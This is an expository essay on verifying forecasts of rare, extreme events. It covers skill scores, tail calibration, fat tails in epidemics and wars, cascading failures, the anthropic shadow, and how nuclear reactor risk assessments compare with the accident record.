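Forecasters of tornadoes and avalanches often either issue a warning or don't. Finley's tornado forecasts showed that the share of correct forecasts is a bad measure of their skill. The share of tornadoes that came with a warning is no better, because it ignores days without tornadoes, so someone who warns every day will score 100%.

*Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast-verification* reports that experts still disagree about what to use instead, more than a century after the debate began. It argues that only the Peirce skill score is adequate. This score is the share of events that came with a warning minus the share of non-events that came with one. Someone who always warns gets zero, and so does someone who never warns. Finley warned of 28 of the 51 tornadoes and gave 72 false alarms on the 2,752 other occasions, so his score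 is 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.52.

An alternative measure, the Heidke skill score, takes the amount by which the share of correct forecasts exceeds the share expected by chance, and divides it by the largest possible improvement over chance. The table compares Finley with an imaginary forecaster who warns ten times as often.

| Forecaster | Warnings | Tornadoes warned of | Warnings that came true | Peirce score | Heidke score |
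|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finley | 100 | 28 of 51 | 28% | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Frequent warner | 1,000 | 48 of 51 | 4.8% | 0.60 | 0.06 |

The two scores rank the forecasters differently. Under the Peirce score, warning of one more tornado makes up for 54 false alarms, because there were 54 times as many non-events as tornadoes. That may be reasonable if a warning only sends people to their cellars for an hour, but not if it makes a city evacuate. The ratio depends only on how rare the event is, not on the consequences of false alarms and missed events. For an event with a 0.1% chance, the ratio would be 999 to one, so the Peirce score can encourage forecasters to warn almost constantly.

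The Peirce score is reasonable as a measure of how well forecasters tell dangerous occasions from safe ones if users weigh the consequences separately, but then it can't determine who should issue the warnings. Other researchers have designed measures that don't shrink to zero as events become rarer. None of these measures would be necessary if forecasters stated probabilities, since each user could then choose when to act.

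### Why a good score is no guarantee about the extremes

Even a proper score applied to every case can miss errors in the tail of a distribution, where the largest and least likely outcomes lie. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that under any proper scoring rule, a forecast with the wrong tail can get an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. The result requires only that the possible forecasts include a distribution with a heavier tail than the true one, and that the expected scores are finite.

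The proof is short. Let *G* be the true distribution and *F* one with a heavier tail, and let S(*P*, *Q*) be the expected score of forecast *P* when the truth is *Q*. Now mix a small share λ of *F* into *G*. Because the score is proper, the mixture's expected score is worse than the truth's by at most

λ/(1 − λ) × [S(*G*, *F*) − S(*F*, *F*)].

The term in brackets is a fixed number, so the whole expression goes to zero as λ does. But for any positive λ, however small, the heavy tail of *F* eventually dominates the mixture, and the factor by which the mixture overstates the risk grows without limit farther into the tail.

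For example, suppose that floods cause an average of $1 million in damage and that the chance of damage above *x* million dollars is e^(−*x*). A forecaster gives this distribution 99.9% of the weight and gives the other 0.1% to a distribution with the same average but a chance of 1/(1 + *x*)² of exceeding *x* million. The true chance of damage above $20 million is about 1 in 485 million per flood, while the forecaster's figure is about 1 in 440,000, or 1,100 times higher. The CRPS is in the same units as the damage. A forecast of the true distribution has an expected score of $500,000, and this forecaster's expected score is less than three cents worse.

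The expected gap in CRPS between two distributions is the same whichever of them is true, so the score penalizes understating the risk as lightly as overstating it, which may seem the more forgivable error. If the mixture were true, a forecaster who left out the heavy tail would understate the chance of a $20 million flood by a factor of 1,100, and would also lose less than three cents in expected score.

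Some forecasts of large losses can be tested despite the theorem. Brehmer and Strokorb note that users often need something less extreme than the shape of the far tail, such as the loss that only 1% of floods exceed, and proper ways to score such a quantile exist. Banks and insurers also use the expected shortfall, which is the average loss beyond a given quantile. No scoring function works for the expected shortfall alone, but *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (Fissler, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives functions that work for the expected shortfall and its quantile together. With several hundred floods on record, one could test a forecast of the 1% loss quite well, but a good result would not show that the forecast is also right about losses ten times larger.

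Using several scoring rules at once doesn't solve the problem either. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that any collection of proper scoring rules has one of two flaws. Either forecasts with tails that are too heavy can get arbitrarily close to the truth's score under every rule in the collection, or the collection is so sensitive that the gap has no upper limit when a forecast's tail is too light. In the second case, the collection can detect a wrong tail but can't rank two forecasters who both got it wrong, and the main purpose of scoring is to rank imperfect forecasters.

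### Checking the tail directly

Allen and colleagues propose a separate check called tail calibration, which uses a high threshold, such as 15 mm of rain in a day. The first part compares how often the outcome exceeded the threshold with how often the forecasts implied it would. The second part checks whether the outcomes that passed the threshold exceeded it by as much as forecast. For example, one in ten of these outcomes should fall in the top tenth of the forecast distribution for amounts above the threshold. A forecast is tail calibrated if both comparisons approach an exact match as the threshold rises.

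The second part can select cases by outcome without repeating the mistake this section began with, because it compares each excess with what the forecaster said would happen if the threshold were passed. An ideal forecaster's statements of that kind are correct at any threshold. The first part uses every case, so it catches people who always predict disaster. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the extremist puts the chance of exceeding a certain level at about 80% on average, but only 5% of outcomes exceed it.

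Allen and colleagues tested their method on 81,548 one-day forecasts of rain at 112 weather stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. The forecasts started from 51 runs of a weather model. Without correction, they assigned zero probability to rain heavier than in any of the runs, and they did badly in the tail. Two statistical corrections made the forecasts much more reliable overall. One assumed that rainfall followed a logistic distribution, and the other used a generalised extreme value distribution, which can have a heavier tail.

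The logistic version's average CRPS was about 1% better, so a forecaster who relied on the usual score would probably have chosen it. But its tail was much too light, so it underestimated the chance of very heavy rain. The version with the extreme value distribution looked well calibrated in the tail on the diagnostic plots, but formal tests were less clear. At 15 mm, this version passed the test of how large the excesses were (*p* = 0.83) but narrowly failed the test of how often they happened (*p* = 0.04). At 5 mm it did the reverse. These tests treat all the forecasts as independent, although one storm can soak many stations, so they probably reject good forecasts too often. The logistic version failed both tests decisively at 10 and 15 mm.

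Tail calibration shows whether a forecast of extremes is reliable, but not whether it is informative. Someone who gives the correct long-run distribution of rainfall every day will pass, even though that forecast never distinguishes a stormy day from a dry one. The check also needs many extreme cases. About 400 of the European observations were above 15 mm, but a day that wet is not a catastrophe. In a town with no disastrous floods on record, there are no excesses over the threshold to measure, and checking how often the threshold was passed again means only counting years without a disaster.

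## What do complex systems add to the difficulty?

Counting the years without a catastrophe can check a forecast, though slowly, if the years are alike and independent. Power grids, financial markets and relations between states rarely meet those conditions. They are complex systems, meaning they have many interacting parts and nobody can predict how the whole will behave by studying each part separately. These interactions can make a few disasters vastly larger than the rest, turn one failure into many, and let a forecast affect the outcome. A large enough catastrophe would also leave nobody to record it.

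### When a few events do most of the harm

The flood damage in the previous section followed an exponential distribution, under which the worst 1% of floods cause about 6% of the total damage. Many kinds of disaster are far more unequal. Statisticians often describe them with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event causes more than *x* in damage is

P(*X* > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^α, for *x* ≥ *m*.

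Here *m* is the size of the smallest event counted, and the tail exponent α controls how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. A low exponent gives a fat tail, in which a few extreme events account for much of the total harm.

Suppose the exponent α is 1.1 and the smallest disaster costs $1 million. When α is above 1, the worst fraction *q* of events accounts for a share *q*^(1 − 1/α) of the expected harm. For the worst 1%, that is 0.01^0.091, or about 66%. But a record of 100 events has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing none of that worst 1%. Such a record would show no sign that anything was missing, but its expected average loss is about $3.8 million, while the true average is $11 million.

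Estimates improve only slowly as the record grows. With 100 events, an estimate of the exponent has a standard error of about 0.11, so an estimate of 1.1 is compatible with anything from about 0.9 to 1.3. If the exponent is 1.3, the average disaster costs $4.3 million. If it is 1 or less, the average is infinite, which in practice means it depends on how large a disaster can get. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) report that with an exponent of about 1.13, it would take 10¹⁴ observations to get an average as reliable as one from 30 observations of a bell curve. They advise forecasters to study the exponent instead of the average, because it is much easier to estimate. In this example, however, even a fairly precise estimate of the exponent leaves the average anywhere between $4.3 million and infinity.

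Fat tails are common in complex systems partly because growth in them often feeds on itself. The more people an epidemic has infected, the more it can infect, so its size is *e*^*r*, where *r* is its total growth. Suppose that *r* varies between epidemics, and that the chance of its exceeding *s* is *e*^(−λ*s*), a distribution with a thin tail. Then

P(*e*^*r* > *x*) = P(*r* > ln *x*) = *x*^(−λ),

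which is a Pareto distribution with exponent λ. Quite ordinary differences in growth therefore produce wildly unequal epidemics, and a small error in forecasting the growth becomes a huge error in the death toll.

Wars can escalate in a similar way. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) studied how the number of deaths changed from year to year in wars between 1946 and 2008. In civil wars, the number stayed the same in 44% of cases, partly because the data spread some totals evenly over several years. When it did change, it was about as likely to rise tenfold as to fall tenfold. The researchers' model produced too few large wars when they left escalation out. The median war between states since 1823 has killed 7,900 people in battle, and the Second World War killed more than 16 million.

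### The argument over COVID-19

These statistical points became a matter of public dispute during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner listed predictions that had been badly wrong. One model forecast more than 23,000 deaths within a month of the state of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. In an earlier swine flu epidemic, modellers had predicted 3,100 to 65,000 deaths in Britain, but there were 457. Ioannidis and colleagues blamed poor data, wrong assumptions and groupthink, among other things. They wanted modellers to state full probability distributions, keep checking them against results, and count the harm done by lockdowns as well as by the virus.

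Taleb and colleagues thought both the forecasters and their critics had missed the point. Cirillo and Taleb had examined 72 historical epidemics and estimated a tail exponent below 1. With a tail that fat, a single-number forecast describes the risk poorly even if it proves correct. Taleb and colleagues argued that the possibility of an enormous death toll was reason enough to act early, and compared waiting for better data to waiting for a crash before putting on a seat belt.

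Ioannidis and colleagues objected that the 72 epidemics were a badly biased sample, because most outbreaks never entered the historical record and the worst were the most likely to be recorded. The first epidemic from sub-Saharan Africa in the sample is HIV/AIDS, dated to 1920. Taleb and colleagues replied that they meant to study extremes, that the sample covered only epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths, and that random subsets of 30 epidemics gave similar exponents. They are right that missing outbreaks with a handful of deaths don't matter. But the random subsets only show what happens if epidemics are missing at random. If chroniclers missed most epidemics with a few thousand deaths but hardly any with millions, every subset will have the same bias, and the tail will look fatter than it is.

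The other objection was that a long lockdown, unlike a seat belt, is expensive. Ioannidis and colleagues compared it to fire insurance that costs more than the house. They also argued that anyone who considers extreme estimates for the virus should consider them for lockdowns too, and cited an estimate of 1.4 million extra deaths from tuberculosis by 2025.

Later events favoured Taleb's side on the size of the danger. Ioannidis and colleagues had contrasted about 450,000 COVID-19 deaths by mid-June 2020 with the more than 50 million deaths of the 1918 influenza. The World Health Organization has since recorded more than seven million COVID-19 deaths. Ioannidis and colleagues had also warned that millions might die in later waves, but an early total from a fat-tailed process is weak evidence that the final total will be small. The fat tail is less helpful for judging what governments should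 have done, because it doesn't show which precautions do more good than harm. Both sides recommended some of the same easy precautions, including masks and avoiding large gatherings.

They also agreed that forecasters should not reduce a skewed distribution to a single number. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who discussed both papers in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), wrote that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard".

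### Failures that spread

Engineers often calculate the chance of an accident by multiplying the chances of separate failures. If two pumps each fail on one day in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail on one day in a million. But suppose one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a fire or the failure of a shared power supply. The chance of losing both on the same day is then about 1 in 100,000, roughly ten times higher.

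In a cascade, the first failure causes the others. When a power line fails, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then overload. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees after a software fault had silenced the control room's alarms, and the resulting cascade cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

A simple model shows why small failures give so little warning of large ones. Suppose that each failure in a power grid directly causes *k* others on average, with the number following a Poisson distribution. If *k* is below 1, the average cascade contains 1/(1 − *k*) failures, which is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. But the share of cascades that stop after a single failure only falls from 41% to 37%. An engineer who looked only at that share would need several hundred power cuts to tell the two grids apart. As *k* approaches 1,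 the distribution of cascade sizes approaches one with a Pareto tail with an exponent of 0.5, which is fatter than the tail in the earlier example. Real grids are more complicated, but their operators face the same problem.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to have accidents. His main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped in March 1979. The backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve then opened to lower the pressure in the reactor and stuck open, while a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back its emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

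Each of these failures was minor, and nobody had foreseen the combination. Perrow thought that accidents like this were inevitable in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that failures can combine in ways that operators neither expect nor understand at the time. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely stops the others from working. Adding safety devices may not help, because they give failures more ways to interact. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

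A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin was more optimistic. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous technology with very few serious accidents. On American aircraft carriers, they found that when the pace increased, decisions passed to whoever had the relevant expertise, and that even the most junior sailor on deck could halt flight operations. Crews trained constantly, and several people watched for the same mistakes.

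The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the safety record of American nuclear weapons. There had been no accidental nuclear detonation, which seemed to favour the Berkeley group, but Sagan found many close calls. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring meant that the wrong alarm went off at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots headed for the runway in nuclear-armed fighters before an officer stopped them. Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. The Berkeley researchers replied that they had never claimed good organisation could make accidents impossible.

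A record without accidents doesn't show which of the two theories is right. Perrow gave no rate for normal accidents, so a decade without one does not refute his theory. The Berkeley group chose organisations with excellent records, some of which may have been lucky. Close calls are more informative because there are more of them, although it takes judgement to say how close each one came to disaster.

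### Warnings that change the outcome

Even a long record may describe a system that no longer exists. Diseases once crossed oceans by ship and now cross them by plane, so the gaps between past pandemics are a doubtful guide to the next one. In a 2006 model by Rauch and Bar-Yam, which Taleb and colleagues cite, enough long-distance travel makes global extinction certain. The model is too simple to establish that for humans, but it shows how a gradual change could make an old record irrelevant. Analysts can avoid the problem by using only recent data, but under the rule of three, a short record with no catastrophes rules out only fairly large risks.

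A forecast can change the system it describes. Suppose a town has a 20% chance of flooding each year, a levee would reduce that to 2%, and the town will build the levee if the official forecast is 10% or more. Any forecast of 10% or more leads the town to build the levee, which lowers the chance to 2%, and any lower forecast leaves the chance at 20%, so whatever number the forecaster publishes will be wrong.

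Once the levee is built, there is a 67% chance of twenty years without a flood. If the risk were still 20% a year, that chance would be only 1.2%, so a naive judge who saw twenty flood-free years would conclude that the forecaster had exaggerated badly.

The forecaster can avoid the contradiction by making two forecasts, 20% without the levee and 2% with it, but only one of them can ever be checked against an outcome. Taleb and colleagues defend warnings as conditional statements of this kind. The American health official Anthony Fauci said in June 2020 that infections could reach 100,000 a day. Taleb and colleagues took this as a statement of what might happen if people did nothing, and so thought it would be a mistake to score it as a forecast.

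Ioannidis and colleagues feared that scientists would use this defence to explain away the failures of COVID-19 models, since forecasters can always credit the precautions when their predictions fail. Both sides have a point. Comparing similar places that reacted differently can help separate a useful warning from a bad forecast, but after a global catastrophe there is no second world to compare with.

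### Risk that traders create

In finance, the reaction can make things worse. The economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin call this endogenous risk, meaning risk that comes from inside the system. They illustrate it with London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that began to sway from side to side when it opened in June 2000. People adjusted their steps to keep their balance, so they started to step together, which made the bridge sway more. It closed two days after opening. Engineers had assumed that a crowd's footsteps would roughly cancel out.

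Prices can make traders act together in the same way. Suppose many banks each hold $100 of shares, paid for with $90 of borrowed money and $10 of their own, and their rules limit their holdings to ten times their own money. If prices fall by 1%, each bank has $99 of shares but only $9 of its own money, so it must sell $9 of shares to get down to $90. In a calm market with plenty of buyers, these sales might lower prices by another 0.1%, and further rounds of selling would bring the total fall to about 1.1%. If buyers are scarce and the sales lower prices by another 0.8%, the same initial 1% fall grows to about 5%.

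A risk model fitted to calm years will learn how markets behave when they are calm and miss how they behave in a crisis. The model can also help to cause a crisis, because banks that use similar models will all decide to sell at the same time. Danielsson argues that measured risk is often lowest while the real danger is building up, because calm markets encourage banks to borrow. *Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) provides some evidence for this. It used up to two centuries of data from 60 countries and found that long periods of unusually low volatility made a banking crisis more likely. For a small investor on an ordinary day, though, it does little harm to assume that prices are unaffected by the models used to predict them.

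### Catastrophes that leave no witnesses

Records that include only survivors can be misleading. A database that lists only the investment funds still in business will overstate how well funds perform. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom applied this idea to human extinction. People can't find an event in their past that would have prevented them from existing, so they may underestimate how often such events happen.

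Suppose that a huge asteroid had a chance *P* of striking the Earth during some past period, and that humans or their ancestors would have survived the impact with a chance *Q*. Given that people exist today, the chance that they will find such an impact in their past is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, this is only 1 in 11. People who took the record at face value would greatly underestimate how often impacts happen. Larger catastrophes have a smaller *Q*, which makes the error worse.

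The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this argument. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that nobody could discover such a catastrophe in their own past, but denies that this biases estimates made from the historical record. Our survival is itself evidence that deadly impacts are rare, and in a simple model this exactly cancels the effect of the missing impacts. The chance that *k* impacts happen in *n* periods and that people survive all of them is

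C(*n*, *k*) (*PQ*)^*k* (1 − *P*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which periods had impacts. For a known *Q*, the factor *Q*^*k* is the same whatever the value of *P*, so it makes no difference to which values of *P* the record favours. The best estimate is *k*/*n*, just as it would be if every impact were harmless. The shadow appears only if one divides by the chance of survival, which means treating survival as no evidence at all.

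That seems wrong in other cases. In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Leslie, fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Defenders of the shadow can reply that there may be many inhabited planets, so some observers would survive no matter how common impacts were. If people should reason as though they had been picked at random from the survivors, the shadow still applies. Philosophers disagree about whether people should reason this way, but Thomas's side seems to have the stronger argument so far.

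Even if the shadow exists, it may not be very large. *A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin, 2022) accepts that it exists but estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of ten to a hundred, which would still leave millions of years. Asteroid estimates can also be checked against craters on the Moon, which record impacts that did not affect survival on Earth, but there is no such check for supervolcanoes.

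### Is the long peace a trend?

Since 1945 there has been no war on the scale of the two world wars, and major powers have rarely fought each other. Historians call this period the long peace. It could mean that war is becoming less dangerous, or that the world has been lucky.

Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the 1940s that wars begin at random at a constant rate and that their sizes follow a power law, as in a Pareto distribution. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) tested this idea on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that it fitted the record well. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the tail exponent was about 0.53, low enough that the average war size would be infinite if the pattern continued without limit.

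Clauset defined a large war as one in the top quarter by battle deaths, meaning at least 26,625. Such wars began about every 2.7 years between 1914 and 1939, but only about every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. To see whether this drop was surprising, Clauset simulated histories with no underlying change by keeping the wars' real starting dates and drawing their sizes at random from the historical ones. In 62% of these histories, there was a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940.

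That test allows the peace to fall anywhere in the 181 years. People with a particular reason to expect a change after the Second World War, such as nuclear weapons or the United Nations, might want to test only that period. A rough calculation from Clauset's counts, 24 large wars in 181 years, gives about a 15% chance of five or fewer in those 64 years. This is more suggestive than 62% but still not strong evidence.

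Clauset calculated that the lull in large wars since the Second World War would have to continue at the same rate for about another 100 years to become statistically significant. Clauset's earlier paper gave a range of 100 to 140 years, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018). Even with no large wars after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. If the underlying risk of war has not changed, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43% per century.

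Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reached a similar conclusion from 565 conflicts over two thousand years. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, so Cirillo and Taleb considered sixty years without one far too short to show a decline. If such wars begin at random at that rate, a gap of at least sixty years has a 52% chance, and by the rule of three, rejecting that rate would take about 280 years without one. Adjusting past death tolls for world population growth shortens the average gap to about 35 years and the required wait to about 105. They also found that the average death toll in the record was probably below the true average. For conflicts above their threshold, the recorded average was 17.7 million after adjusting for population, while they estimated a true average of 36.9 million,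 even with deaths capped at the world's population.

Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, criticise both studies. They complain that Cirillo and Taleb have not shared their data with other researchers, and that a single test covering two thousand years can miss a recent change. If a coin is fair for 500 tosses and then lands heads only 30% of the time for the next 65, the whole series will still look much like that of a fair coin. Spagat and van Weezel could reject the hypothesis of no change when they combined three changes to the method, measuring wars by deaths per 100,000 people in the world, including civil wars and putting the break at 1950.

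Clauset objects to the first change because dividing by the world's population assumes that a larger population in Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier, and because it nearly always makes violence seem to decline. But deaths per person measure the danger war poses to an average individual, while total deaths measure how large wars get, so one can fall while the other stays the same.

Other researchers have looked for the date of a change instead of assuming one. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found breaks around 1910 and 1950, and less consistently in the 1830s and the 1990s. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used the same 95 interstate wars as Clauset and found that 1950 was the most likely date of a change. *Pi-Change* (2026) reports breaks at 1913 and 1946, but its method favours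 dates the user supplies, in this case 1914 and 1939, so it adds little independent support.

Together, these studies make it fairly likely that something about war changed in the middle of the twentieth century. But they detect changes in the whole distribution of war sizes, which depends mostly on ordinary wars, while the chance of another world war depends on the tail. Spagat and van Weezel point out that the record also fits a hypothesis under which wars with more than 5 million battle deaths became almost impossible after 1945. The 81 years since 1945 favour that hypothesis by only about 1.6 to 1 over a 43% chance per century of another war as deadly as the Second World War.

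## What happened when calculated accident risks were compared with the record?

The chance of another world war has to be estimated from the record of past wars, because nobody has a blueprint of relations between states. Engineers can use a nuclear reactor's blueprint to calculate the chance of accidents that no one has seen, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. Serious reactor accidents are rare, but pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates and use them in the calculation. Reactors have now had enough serious accidents for people to compare the calculations with the record.

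### How the calculation works

An assessment starts with something that could go wrong, such as a burst pipe or a power cut. The analyst draws an event tree, which branches at each safety system depending on whether it works or fails. To find the chance that a system fails, the analyst draws a fault tree, which shows which combinations of broken parts and human errors could cause the failure. Multiplying the chances along one path of the event tree gives the chance of one accident sequence. Adding up the chances of all the sequences that end in badly damaged fuel gives the core damage frequency, which is the expected number of such accidents per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

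Real models are enormous. The one for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has 309 event trees, 4,260 fault trees and more than 10,000 pages of documentation, according to Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*. But a single path is enough to show where very small numbers come from. Imagine a plant with a 5% chance each year of losing outside power. It has two backup diesel generators, each with a 2% chance of failing when needed. If both fail, there is a 10% chance that nobody restores power before the core overheats. If the failures are independent, the chance of core damage by this route is

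0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.000002,

or 1 in 500,000 a year.

Now let 5% of generator failures have a cause that disables every generator at once, such as a flood or a batch of bad fuel. A handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, gives a simple way to allow for this, called the beta factor model. If *Q* is the chance that a given generator fails, and β is the share of failures that have a common cause, the chance that all *k* generators fail is

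((1 − β)*Q*)ᵏ + β*Q*.

| Backup generators | Chance of core damage a year if failures are independent | Chance if 5% of failures disable every generator |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 147,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 199,000 |

The shared cause makes the accident more than three times as likely with two generators and about 126 times as likely with three. A third generator would cut the risk fiftyfold if failures were independent, but here it cuts the risk by only about a quarter, because the flood would disable that generator too.

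In March 2011 a tsunami disabled twelve of the 13 backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, calculates that if each generator had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing twelve in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion.

Failures with a common cause have been hard to quantify since the method was first applied to reactors, in the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975. In 1978, a review group called the Lewis Committee found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures, partly because its analysts couldn't quantify these failures, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006). Analysts now have data on them, but mostly for matching parts within one system. In 1998, at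 the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, the packing failed in both an electric pump and a steam-driven one, two types that analysts normally assume fail independently. The NRC advises analysts not to model such failures explicitly, even though this may understate the risk, because the data are so scarce that including them would add more uncertainty than benefit.

### Eight accidents in 15,000 reactor-years

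The NRC's goal is a calculated core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The makers of newer reactors have claimed much lower frequencies. Areva calculated about 1 in 1.4 million for its EPR design, and Westinghouse about 1 in 2 million for its AP1000. Officials at India's state nuclear company gave 1 in 10 million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam, and a former head of the country's Atomic Energy Commission called the chance of an accident in India "1-in-infinity".

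Raju compared these figures with the record up to the end of 2012, when the world's reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. Raju counted eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors, or about 1 per 1,900 reactor-years. Two were at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), three were at Fukushima Daiichi (2011), and the others were at Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Greifswald in East Germany (1989). If the true rate were 1 per 10,000 reactor-years, one would expect about 1.5 accidents, and the chance of eight or more would be about 0.02% if accidents are independent.

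Raju wanted to know how likely it is, given the record, that the true rate is as low as the calculated one. Answering that takes Bayes' theorem and a starting assumption, and Raju's was that all accident rates were equally likely beforehand. After *n* accidents in *T* reactor-years, the probability density of the true rate λ is then

*T* (λ*T*)ⁿ e^(−λ*T*) / *n*!

The area under this curve up to a claimed rate is the chance that the true rate is at least as low as claimed. For the EPR's claimed rate, that chance is about 5 in 10²⁴, or 3 in 10¹⁸ if the three meltdowns at Fukushima count as one accident.

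The conclusion depends little on treating all rates as equally likely, though this favours high rates because there is far more room between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 than below 1 in a million. If every tenfold range has the same starting probability instead, the chance for the EPR's figure is still only about 5 in 10²¹.

A better objection is that reactors have become safer. Raju tested this by letting the accident rate fall exponentially, by up to a factor of fifty, as the industry gained experience. The chance that the current rate is as low as the EPR's figure rose to 3 in 10¹⁶, or to 1 in 10¹¹ if Fukushima is counted as one accident. Raju also allowed for regional differences by assuming that French reactors were twice as safe as the world average, but the chance that the EPR would meet its claimed rate of large radioactive releases was still about 2 in 10¹⁹.

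These checks are less decisive than they appear. The EPR's claimed rate is about 740 times lower than the historical average, and no EPR had started up by 2012. With eight accidents on record and improvement capped at a factor of fifty, the lowest current rate that fits well is about 1 in 24,000. The claim is therefore rejected largely because of the cap, which may be too low. Wheatley and colleagues estimate from near misses that the rate at American reactors fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island.

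Raju also argues that the nuclear industry doesn't believe its own risk figures. Indian law limits compensation for a nuclear accident to about 25 billion rupees. If the chance of an accident at Kudankulam were really 1 in 10 million a year, insuring a reactor for that amount should cost about 2,500 rupees a year, less than many people pay to insure a car. Yet foreign suppliers refused to sell reactors to India while they faced even part of this liability. They might have feared that an Indian government would ignore the limit after a disaster, but at those odds even a bill the size of Fukushima's would be cheap to insure.

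The problem also occurs outside reactors. Boeing estimated that the batteries on its 787 airliner would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but they did so twice in the first 52,000. If the estimate had been right, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 74,000.

### The regulator's reply

Several other researchers published similar comparisons after Fukushima. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) wrote the NRC's answer to them in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*.

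The accident counts are open to dispute. The NRC defines core damage as damage severe enough that the radioactive material released from the fuel could significantly affect public health if it escaped. At Saint-Laurent in 1969, only about 50 kg of fuel melted. The worldwide estimates that Siu and colleagues reviewed used 3 to 11 accidents and gave rates from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,250. Estimates for particular groups of reactors ranged more widely, from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. Wheatley and colleagues, who mention a common threshold of 1% of the core melting, count five accidents and leave out Saint-Laurent and Greifswald.

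How Fukushima is counted makes an even bigger difference. Raju counts three accidents there because all three reactors contributed to the total reactor-years, and that is the right way to calculate an average rate. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. The table shows how much the choice of count matters, using 15,247 reactor-years throughout.

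| Accidents counted | Number | Observed rate | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju's list | 8 | 1 in 1,900 | 0.02% |
| Raju's list, Fukushima as one | 6 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.5% |
| Wheatley and colleagues' list | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 2% |
| Wheatley and colleagues' list, Fukushima as one | 3 | 1 in 5,100 | 20% |

Siu and colleagues mainly object that a worldwide average makes sense only if all reactors are "exchangeable", meaning they have the same design and run under the same conditions. Chernobyl's reactor was very different from any commercial reactor in the United States. Even among American plants, calculated rates range from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000, with an average of about 1 in 20,000, and estimates for new designs range from about 1 in 25 million to 1 in 500,000.

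The American record is reasonably consistent with that average. It includes one core-damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. At a constant rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one such accident would have been 17%. But the record does little to confirm the average. By the rule of three, a hundred reactors would have to run for 600 years without an accident to show that their rate was below 1 in 20,000.

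Siu and colleagues also note that calculated risks have fallen. Assessments from the mid-1990s implied a 1% chance each year of core damage somewhere in the United States, and more recent ones imply about 0.5%. Even the lower figure does not treat core damage as practically impossible, as "1-in-infinity" would. They acknowledge that part of the fall came from changes to the models rather than the plants, so it is unclear how much safer the plants became.

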